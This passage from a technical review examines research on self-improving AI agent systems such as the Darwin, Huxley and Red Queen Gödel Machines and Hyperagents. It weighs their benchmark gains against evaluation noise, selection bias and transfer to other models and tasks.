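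The Polyglot run, in which o3-mini solved the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents, gives a reason for doubt. When Zhang and colleagues later ran the agents on Claude, the first one solved 32.0% of the full benchmark and the best evolved one solved 33.3%. The evolved scaffold hardly helped Claude with these tasks, even though it doubled o3-mini's score. If self-editing helped in that run, it was probably through something the Polyglot score doesn't measure, such as safer changes to large files.

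*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) describes a related problem. A changed scaffold may score well because the model wrote a good change, because the agent used it well, or because the agent was already capable. Most studies pair one improver with one agent, so they cannot separate these causes. Varying the improver and the agent independently solves this.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by what its descendants achieve, using a measure called clade metaproductivity. Such a measure would add little if benchmark scores reliably predicted how well agents modify themselves.

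### Hyperagents

For tasks outside programming, where skill at the task is an even weaker indicator of skill at self-modification, *Hyperagents* separates the two. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The meta agent does the job that o1 did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Both parts start out very simple. The task agent makes one request to the model and returns the reply. The meta agent has a command runner and an editor, and is told to modify any part of the code. It also has access to earlier test results and the number of iterations left. The archive and the rule for choosing parents are much like those of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

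Zhang and colleagues evolved hyperagents for two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, which is code that scores the movements of a simulated four-legged robot. A learning algorithm then trains the robot to earn a high score. During the search, the agent had to write a function that made the robot walk forward, and in the held-out test it had to write a new one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible.

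They ran each method five times, for 100 iterations each. The table shows median test scores, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
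| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The full system clearly beat the version with a fixed meta agent on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that these differences are significant at p < 0.05 on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If they compared five pairs of runs, they must have used a one-sided test or an approximation, because the exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with so few pairs. But the intervals don't overlap, so the advantage is probably real.

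The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The initial agent scored zero in paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the model couldn't assess papers. An evolved agent that accepted nearly every paper was right 49% of the time, so about 0.5 is a more useful baseline. The rise from there to 0.710 is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than the rise from zero in the table. The fixed meta agent's score of zero likewise means that, in most runs, it hardly got past the formatting problem.

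The customized Darwin Gödel Machine is a stronger competitor. Its agents also edit themselves, but a fixed step chooses what they should change, and people had rewritten that step's instructions for the new tasks. The full Hyperagents system scored higher on both tasks, but neither difference was significant. Rewriting the instructions by hand therefore brought most of the gain that came from making the whole improver editable. In programming, where the original instructions already suited the task, hyperagents reached 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. So far, a fully editable improver has mainly replaced human work on the instructions, without clearly doing better.

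A side experiment on choosing parents gave a similar result. When agents could rewrite a rule that initially chose parents at random, the average score over the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written rule. None of these differences was significant.

### Carrying the improver to a new task

To measure the improver by itself, Zhang and colleagues introduced improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts with a task agent A and may produce up to k new versions, but it can't change itself during the test:

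imp@k = score of the best new version − score of A

Validation tasks determine which version is best, and both scores come from separate test tasks. If k = 50 and an improver raises the test score from 0.20 to 0.45, its imp@50 is 0.25.

The new task was to grade solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent gives each solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, none of which had involved grading. They chose the hyperagents whose descendants had improved on them the most, rather than relying on the hyperagents' own scores, and gave less weight to improvements that took more steps. An improvement of 0.10 counted as 0.06 if it took one step and 0.036 if it took two.

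They then removed either the task agent's changes or the meta agent's changes, to find out which part mattered:

| What came from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | Results of the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

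All five evolved meta agents beat all five runs with the initial meta agent on a task they had not evolved for, which is the best evidence in the field that an improver can itself improve. Agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of zero on the same task, so the human instructions written for the earlier tasks didn't carry over.

The evolved meta agents had developed general methods. Some recorded scores across generations and checked whether the recent average was rising. Some kept notes for later versions. According to one note, generation 55 reviewed papers most accurately but was too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine their strengths. Another meta agent added a check for one-sided answers. The check detected the reviewer that accepted almost everything, and correcting this raised accuracy from 49% to 63%.

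Formatting complicates this result too. The initial grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong form, so part of the 0.630 came from fixing that. According to one evolved grader's instructions, about 35% of solutions deserve full marks. A grader that gave every solution full marks would then score about 0.35, and measured from that baseline, the same final grader's imp@50 would be only about 0.28. The evolved meta agents were certainly better at turning a broken grader into a working one, but it is less clear how much better they are at improving a grader that already works.

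In a further run, Zhang and colleagues gave an evolved meta agent ProofAutoGrader, a good human-designed grader, and let it continue for 200 iterations. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because the new grader recognized more partly correct solutions. A matching run with the initial meta agent would be needed to tell how much the earlier evolution contributed.

### Does the improvement speed up?

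Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. In their longest comparison, hyperagents from the earlier runs and new ones both worked on grading for 200 iterations, and both could edit their meta agents. Earlier evolution gave the experienced hyperagents a head start, but the new ones had almost caught up by the end. The experienced ones reached 0.640 and the new ones 0.610, which is not a significant difference.

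The experienced hyperagents had also reached 0.630 after 50 iterations with their meta agents fixed. Running four times as many iterations and allowing further changes to the meta agents therefore added only 0.010. According to Zhang and colleagues, progress levels off within a few hundred iterations.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* found a similar pattern in text-based games. One frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays the games, rewrites the scaffold and, in the full version, also rewrites the strategy for changing the scaffold. The top layer, which rewrites that strategy, can't change itself. The scores show average progress through each game, out of 100:

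| Game | Initial scaffold | Fixed strategy | Editable strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Crafter | 11.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
| NLE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The editable strategy did better in every game, though the difference in NLE was negligible, and it used extra computation. On held-out tasks from another game, BabaIsAI, the editable strategy made almost no difference. Both versions scored at least 96% on two of the three groups of tasks, which were too easy to show a difference. On the hardest group, the editable strategy scored 36% and the fixed one 34%.

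The largest gain usually came in the first of five iterations. The system rewrites its strategy only at the end of each iteration, so it had usually made most of its progress before the improver changed.

These slowdowns don't rule out acceleration under other conditions. A benchmark has a maximum score, and the last few points are usually the hardest, so an improver could keep getting better while its measured gains shrank. Counting iterations can also overstate progress, because an evolved meta agent may send more requests to the model in each iteration and so look faster while using more computation. A fairer experiment would take the meta agents from successive stages of a run, give each the same working agent to improve and the same computing budget, and measure imp@k on tasks that are new to all of them.

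## Keeping an archive and choosing which agents to build on

A search needs a rule for choosing which agent to change next. Promptbreeder overwrites the losers of its tournaments, while the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every agent that can still edit code and often builds on old ones. Keeping and reusing old agents is a practice from open-endedness research, which studies how a process can keep producing new things instead of settling on one best answer.

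### Open-endedness and stepping stones

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Products are novel if later ones become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, and learnable if studying more of the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict. Television static isn't learnable, because watching it doesn't help anyone predict the next pattern. If a program converges on one design, its products soon stop being novel.

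Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Once researchers have chosen an observer, they can test the system, for example by having people or language models judge what it produces. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree.

Hill-climbing, by contrast, always modifies the best design so far and keeps a change only if the score rises, so it stops at the first design that no single change improves. A varied population makes this less likely but isn't enough to make the search open-ended. For example, the MAP-Elites search for walking robots had 1,728 cells for different body shapes. Once every cell holds a good robot, the search can only refine those robots.

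Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that people often reach ambitious goals through stepping stones that look nothing like the goal. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, a picture of a car descended from one that looked like an alien's face. Anyone trying to breed a car would probably have discarded the face. In agent evolution, a stepping stone is a weak variant with a feature that becomes useful only after a descendant adds something else.

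### The archive, the best agent and the latest agent

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing parents in the Darwin Gödel Machine:

| Agent that the search changes next | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive, favouring high scores and few children | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

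The last row is a weak comparison, because without an archive one bad edit burdens every later agent.

Comparing the archive with always building on the best agent is a fairer test, and the archive scored 10.3 points higher on SWE-bench and 8 points higher on Polyglot. The Polyglot gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because repeated runs of the full system gave similar scores on that benchmark.

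The archive may instead have helped by reducing the effect of lucky scores. If an agent gets a high score by luck, a search that always builds on the highest-scoring agent will keep modifying it until another agent beats that inflated score. An archive spreads the attempts over more parents. Researchers could separate this explanation from the stepping-stone one by retesting the leading agent several times before building on it. If the search with an archive still did better, stepping stones would be the more likely reason.

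### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents on the assumption that they will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. The title refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his concept of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search was guided by each agent's own score. When this score was compared after each run with the best score among the agent's descendants, the correlation was only 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. An estimate based on the agent's whole clade (the agent and all its descendants) had correlations of 0.778 and 0.626.

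The mismatch is probably real, but its size is uncertain. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results, and without that weighting the SWE-bench figures are much closer, at 0.406 and 0.512. The two figures come from separate runs with different agents. Noise in an agent's own score also lowers the correlation, even if good agents do tend to have good descendants.

The estimate, which Wang, Piękos and colleagues call clade metaproductivity (CMP), is simple:

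estimated CMP = S / (S + F)

Here S is the number of tasks that the agent and all its descendants have solved, and F is the number they have failed. Suppose two agents have two children each:

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Agent B | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would be almost twice as likely to choose agent A as agent B, because A's own score is higher. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose B, because B's children have improved on it.

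It doesn't choose B every time, however. For each agent it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the clade's success rate, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. This method is called Thompson sampling. The distribution is

Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F))

The distribution is wide when an agent has few results, so a little-tested agent is sometimes chosen. The factor τ starts at 1 and grows as the budget is used, which makes the choice less random. If A and B were the only candidates, B would be chosen in about 93% of draws at the start and 98% once half the budget was used.

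The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing agents from creating them. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each working child on dozens of tasks straight away, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one task at a time, usually on an agent that has done well so far. It creates another agent only when the number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 tests, it can create about 55 agents, compared with only 13 if each were tested on 60 tasks. At the end, it chooses the best agent using a cautious estimate of each one's success rate, so an agent that solved 40 of 60 tasks beats one that solved 3 of 3.

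Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a search with access to the exact CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's machine, under simplifying assumptions, such as that proofs use no resources. The exact CMP is the expected score of the best agent in the clade at the end of the search. The estimated CMP is instead an average of past results, and the theorem doesn't establish how close it is to the exact value.

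One comparison gave each method the same number of tests and the same starting agent, which scored 40.0% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, although SICA broke down partway through. On Polyglot, they scored 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, respectively. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck, but it also used less than half the processor time.

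A larger run with 8,000 tests raised the agent's score on the full SWE-bench Verified from 53.2% to 61.4%. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, the evolved agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the first agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent using the same model. The search had therefore found changes that also helped on new tasks. Showing that clade-based selection was responsible would require comparison with a Darwin Gödel Machine run of the same size.

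### Using the rest of the archive

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the whole archive to choose a parent, but each change still starts from one agent's failure on one task. Several systems from 2026 base each change on more information. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets two parents share their records. *Mendel Gödel Machine* compares related attempts before making a change. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced population-centered evolution, which looks for patterns across all the agents.

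Each row of this table compares a newer method with an older one that used the same models:

| Newer method | Older method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-Evolving Agents | Darwin Gödel Machine | 71.0% against 56.7% | 88.3% against 68.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | 78.3% against 73.3% | 93.2% against 77.9% |
| Population-centered evolution | Group-Evolving Agents | 72.1% against 68.9% | 96.7% against 90.8% |

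Scores from different rows are not comparable. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) also notes that the published results come from different language models. For example, the Mendel Gödel Machine's first agent, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, already scored 68.3% on SWE-bench, well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent from 2025.

Group-Evolving Agents picks parents that score well and solve different tasks from their nearest rivals. It pools their earlier code changes and the logs of their failures, and each parent uses the pool to produce a child. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool changes that drove the improvement. Their best agent had eight of them, while the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine had five. The four it lacked had appeared in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, but on branches that didn't lead to that agent. This is good evidence that keeping lineages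 separate can waste useful discoveries.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The two methods also chose parents differently, so sharing may not explain the whole gain. The SWE-bench scores appear to come from different sets of tasks, since no whole number of solved tasks gives 71.0% of 60 or 56.7% of the full 500. Both runs also switched to a stronger model partway through, so the total rise from 20.0% to 71.0% isn't due to the scaffold alone.

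**The Mendel Gödel Machine** chooses parents the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but also compares the same agent on two tasks and two agents from different lineages on the same task. If only one of those two agents solved the task, the other tries to work out what made the difference and writes its own version of it without copying code.

Comparing failed tasks can narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of the scaffold, any of which could be faulty. If a second failed task depends on only two of those parts, and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in one of those two. The paper proves that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely in a simplified model that assumes they are informative. In simulations without that assumption, the method did no better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

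In the real Polyglot experiment, the score fell from 93.2% to 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and to 74.6% without comparisons between agents. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither comparison, scored 77.9%. Either comparing tasks without comparing agents lowers the score, or scores vary by several points from run to run. The transfer results are more encouraging. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the score on a subset of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold lowered it to 13.3%.

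**Population-centered evolution** began with the observation that a population can solve more tasks than its best member. In one run of Group-Evolving Agents, the agents had together solved nine more of the 60 search tasks than the best agent. Population-centered evolution has a model read every agent's attempt at a task and report what the successes and failures have in common. On one Django task, six of 17 attempts had succeeded and ten had produced no repair. Earlier agents had allowed more retries, which didn't reliably help. Using the report, the improver found that the parent could finish without checking whether it had produced a repair, and added that check to the child.

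Yan and colleagues ran each method twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. Every run of the new method found a higher-scoring agent than any run of Group-Evolving Agents. Comparing agents seems to matter more than the amount of information the improver gets. The best Polyglot search score was at most 93.3% when the improver received a separate summary of every agent's attempt, and at least 98.3% when it received comparisons.

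The gap between the population and its best agent is harder to interpret, because an agent's results vary between tests. When Yan and colleagues retested the best agent from Group-Evolving Agents five times on the 60 Polyglot tasks, it averaged 92.0% but solved every task at least once. Twenty equally capable but slightly unreliable agents would also solve more tasks together than any one of them solves in a single test, so some of the apparent differences in ability within a population may be due to chance.

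### Whether a fixed benchmark allows open-endedness

In a Polyglot run of twenty generations, population-centered evolution reached 100% on the search tasks in the second generation. After that, a better agent could not get a higher score. Group-Evolving Agents rewards novelty as well as performance, but it measures novelty by which tasks an agent solves. An agent that solves the same tasks as four others gets a novelty of zero, even if its code is completely different.

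An archive can help a search explore, but it can't remove the limit set by a fixed benchmark. Once the score has reached its maximum, selection no longer favours useful new designs over useless ones. The archive could still gain new designs after the scores level off, because the number of possible programs is unlimited. Whether the search would then count as open-ended under the definition by Hughes and colleagues would depend on the observer. A programmer reading the code might keep finding new mechanisms that make sense, while someone who looked only at the scores would find nothing new.

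Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Darwin Gödel Machine is limited to a single objective and suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents. POET, a system from 2019, had already evolved simulated walkers along with the obstacle courses they had to cross.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system that evolves some of its evaluators. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the idea that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

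Each variant in the archive contains agents that do the work, agents that evaluate it and a meta agent that can edit them all. The search runs in epochs. In each epoch, one fixed evaluator judges all the work, so the scores stay comparable. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on examples that people have already judged, such as accepted and rejected papers. If a rival does better than the current evaluator, it takes over in the next epoch. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and rescores old agents when it needs them.

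Testing evaluators against human judgments limits how far they can drift. If every measured accuracy is within two percentage points of the true value, a new evaluator can be at most four points worse than the one it replaces. Without such a check, agents and evaluators could converge on a standard that no person would accept.

The main comparison is between the Red Queen Gödel Machine and a version of Hyperagents that chooses parents by clade and keeps its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, both systems used GPT-6 Astra and the benchmark's own tests, but the Red Queen Gödel Machine also evolved a code reviewer. Its best agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks at low reasoning effort, compared with 75.0% for the Hyperagents version and 68.8% for the model in a simple scaffold. On Polyglot, the lead was smaller, at 71.7% to 69.9%. An evolved evaluator can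 therefore help even when objective tests exist, though the benefit varies.

Evolved evaluators matter more for tasks that have no objective test, such as writing scientific papers. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers from the Red Queen Gödel Machine's best evolved writer, compared with 21.8% for the system with fixed evaluators. One of the four reviewers also came from the Red Queen Gödel Machine, but without it the averages are still about 44% and 26%. No human reviewers read the papers, so the result shows only that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some it hadn't evolved with.

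The results for mathematical proofs are weaker. The best evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7, while a human-designed one scored 4.07, a difference well within the margin of error. The human-designed prover earned full marks more often.

Changing the evaluation also let Iacob and colleagues correct a bias. The reviewer evolved by the comparison system accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. The researchers collected AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 29–31% of papers from the evolved writers and 32% of the human ones. But half of the human papers had actually been accepted, so the reviewer reached similar rates partly by being too strict with both groups.

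In another experiment, Iacob and colleagues changed the tasks instead of the evaluator. They used the robot reward design task from Hyperagents, and the search put larger and larger obstacles in the walking robot's path. The held-out test required the robot to jump. All five runs produced a jumping robot, compared with three of five when the walking task stayed the same. Five runs are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that changing the tasks can help produce skills that the search never tested.

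The Red Queen Gödel Machine comes closer to open-endedness than its predecessors because its standards can change during a search. But people still choose the kinds of work, the obstacles and the examples used to test the evaluators. Those examples are also a fixed benchmark. If an evaluator matched every human judgment in them, there would be no way to tell whether another evaluator was better unless people added new examples or objectives.

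## How much of a measured gain is real and inherited

All the searches described so far choose agents by their test scores, and every test score is partly luck. An agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next with the same code and the same model. Its score therefore has two parts:

measured score = true success rate + evaluation noise

An agent's true success rate is its average score over endless repeats of the same test. Evaluation noise is the difference between that average and the score from one run. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick an agent that was lucky as well as good, so the winner's score is usually higher than its true success rate. This is called selection bias, or the winner's curse. An agent's children can't inherit the part of its score that came from luck.

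### Copied code and inherited advantage

A child agent starts with a copy of its parent's code, but it keeps the parent's advantage only if the edit to that code does no damage and the advantage still helps on the next tasks.

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, describes an edit that destroyed a gain. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its own scaffold five times using tasks from five benchmarks, then twice more using mostly a new kind of task. The last two updates expanded the scaffold from 430 lines to 524 and lowered its score on GAIA2, which simulates requests on a mobile phone, from 47 to 38. One rule in the final update made a whole category of GAIA2 tasks impossible.

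### How much scores vary between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' scores vary when the same test is repeated. It covered twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Each combination attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times. A combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation of its scores was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, didn't make the scores steadier.

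Small differences early in a run can change what the agent does in the rest of it. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

Scores on a single task can vary even more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office software and gives partial credit. One agent's score on the same task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679, although the software started in the same state each time. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation, but a search that scores each agent on 50 or 60 tasks reduces it much less than a test with 500.

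### The best of 40 equal agents

Suppose a search produces 40 agents that are all equally good. Each solves 40% of tasks in the long run, and the search tests each one once on 60 tasks. If every attempt were an independent draw with a 40% chance of success, the standard deviation of a score would be

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.063

or 6.3 points. The highest of 40 such scores is on average about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent would appear to solve about 54% of the tasks. It would seem to have gained 14 points on the others, and a second test would put it back at about 40%.

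The 6.3 points are an upper bound, because all the agents face the same tasks, which aren't equally hard. Suppose every agent always solves 12 of the 60 tasks, never solves 24, and solves each of the remaining 24 half the time. The average is still 40%, but only the last 24 tasks add noise. The standard deviation falls to 4.1 points and the best apparent score to about 49%.

Real noise falls below the bound by varying amounts. For an agent that solved 63.5% of the 500 tasks in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives a bound of 2.2 points, and the measured noise was 1.1 points. For another agent, which solved 22.3%, the bound is 1.9 points and the measured noise was 1.8.

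### The breeder's equation

Real agents do differ, so part of a high score usually reflects a real advantage. Animal breeders face the same problem when they select the cows that give the most milk, since some of those cows merely had a good year. They predict the next generation with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, which is how far the chosen parents measured above the population average. R is the response, which is how far above that average their offspring are expected to be. The factor h² is heritability. *Heritability* (2026) writes it, for the simplest case, as the variance that comes from genes divided by the total variance. For agents that pass on exact copies of their code, the corresponding ratio is

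h² = (true spread)² / ((true spread)² + (noise)²)

where both spreads are standard deviations. Suppose the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise is 6.3 points. Then h² = 25 / (25 + 40), or about 0.38. An agent that measured 12 points above average is expected to be only about 4.6 points better than average. Among the 40 equal agents, the true spread is zero, so h² is zero and none of the winner's lead is inherited.

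This calculation applies to an unmodified copy. A real child also carries an edit, whose average effect has to be added. If the average edit lowers the score by 3 points, the child's expected advantage falls from 4.6 points to 1.6. A lineage can still improve when the average edit is harmful, because the search makes many children and needs only a few good ones, as long as it can identify them.

Plant and animal breeders have long used the breeder's equation. According to *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026), researchers have also used it to predict the progress of evolutionary algorithms. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), Hu and Tang applied it to language models that rewrite their own instructions. In their experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped.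 After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points on average, depending on the task and model.

Hu and Tang also measured how much of a winner's lead was real. In each generation, the model wrote several rewrites, and the best one was chosen by its scores on a set of items. They measured its lead over the average rewrite on those items and again on other items. With 16 items for choosing, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained on the other items. The equation assumes bell-shaped differences, so its predictions were somewhat too optimistic when a few rewrites were disastrous.

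Another way to estimate heritability is to plot each child's score against its parent's, using the archive of an evolutionary search. The slope of the best-fitting line is the share of the parent's measured advantage that reappears in the child. One could calculate this slope from the released logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, although its agents' scores come from different numbers of tasks. The correlations that Wang, Piękos and colleagues reported for that system don't measure heritability in this sense, because they compare an agent with its best descendant.

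*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) traced inheritance in a language model's search for equations that fit scientific data. Useful terms survived only weakly from one generation to the next, while terms that contributed little piled up. With the same budget, equations based on selected parents did no better than equations written from scratch, and each approach fully solved 16 problems. Inheritance may matter more for agents, because an agent's program is much larger than an equation and starting over loses more.

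### Gains that disappeared on retesting

In their main study, Hu and Tang had small Qwen models improve an instruction for up to 20 generations. In each generation, the model wrote four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of items. They then tested the final instruction on 600 held-out items. When the fixed set had 16 items, the score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy. When it had 256 items, the score was 1 to 5 points higher.

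The same bias appeared in GEPA, a prompt optimizer that learns from records of failures. Hu and Tang ran it with Qwen3.5-4B and 16 validation items on three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving maths problems (GSM8K).

| Task | Gain on the validation items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
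| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

When GEPA was restarted from its own best program, its log showed a further gain of 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The gains in an optimizer's own log are usually overstated. This doesn't undermine GEPA's published results, because they came from separate test sets.

A gain can shrink on new items because the original score was lucky or because the instruction suited the original items better than others. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of luck by rescoring agents on the same tasks. The agents came from eight runs of GEPA and eight of SkillOpt-Lite, which evolves written advice known as skills, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. During evolution, each agent attempted each task once, and by those scores the agents had gained 6.9 to 9.0 points. When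 every agent was given eight new attempts at each task, the change since the start was between +0.4 and −3.2 points, so the apparent gains were luck.

Zeng and colleagues argue that language models propose useful changes but that the searches fail to recognize them. They had a model write 100 skills and tested each one 16 times on each of ten tasks. The average success rate was 49.2%, and picking the best skill separately for each task raised it to 61.8%. Most of that 12.6-point rise was selection bias. Identical skills would have shown a rise of about 9.3 points by chance, so real differences between the skills account for only about 3.3 points. One skill scored 8.3 points above average across all ten tasks, which Zeng and colleagues offer as evidence that a single skill can help on every task. That evidence is weak, because the best of 100 equally good skills could lead by up to about 10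 points by chance after 160 attempts each.

In a further experiment, choosing between two skills by their scores after one attempt each identified the better skill 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better. The differences between these pieces of advice were small, though, and a search can detect larger ones. If a new editing tool raises an agent's success rate by 20 percentage points, the improvement will usually be detectable even on 60 tasks.

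### How much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain is real

Luck alone can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's results. If all 80 children in its Polyglot search had been exactly as good as the first agent, which solved 14% of the 50 search tasks, the best of them would have scored about 26% by chance. The best child actually scored 38.0%.

The full benchmark of 225 tasks gives a better idea of the real gain. The best agent solved 69 of them (30.7%) and the first agent solved 32 (14.2%). If each agent solved as many of the 50 search tasks as before, the best agent solved 28.6% of the other 175 and the first agent 14.3%. The gain would then be about 14 points on tasks that played no part in the search, or roughly 60% of the 24-point gain on the search tasks.

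Zhang and colleagues take the similar scores from their three Polyglot searches (40.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points) as evidence that the results are consistent and reproducible. The similarity does show that the search reliably finds high-scoring agents, but selection bias can also produce similar scores across runs. If the search were repeated many times with 40 equally good agents, the best score would stay near 54%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results follow a bell curve, a measured standard deviation of 2.3 points is compatible with a true one anywhere between about 1 and 14 points.

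Zhang and colleagues describe only one run on SWE-bench, so we don't know how much the result varies between searches. Luck probably affects the final score of 50.0% less than the Polyglot score, because it comes from 200 tasks. An agent attempted the last 140 only if it had solved more than 40% of the first 60 and was among the two best in the archive. This rule favours agents that were lucky on the first 60 tasks, but the extra tasks reduce the effect of that luck. An agent that scored 6 points too high on the first 60 would be only about 2 points too high on all 200.

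### Transfer to other models, benchmarks and languages

Zhang and colleagues also tested their best agents with models and on benchmarks that they had not used to select those agents. These tests are free of selection bias and show whether an advantage holds under different conditions.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
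| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The third row is the best evidence that the search found something general. An agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the first agent's Polyglot score of 14.2% and nearly matched the 30.7% of the agent evolved on Polyglot. It did so with a different model, since the SWE-bench search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Polyglot test used o3-mini. A search that never used a Polyglot task therefore produced most of the improvement on Polyglot.

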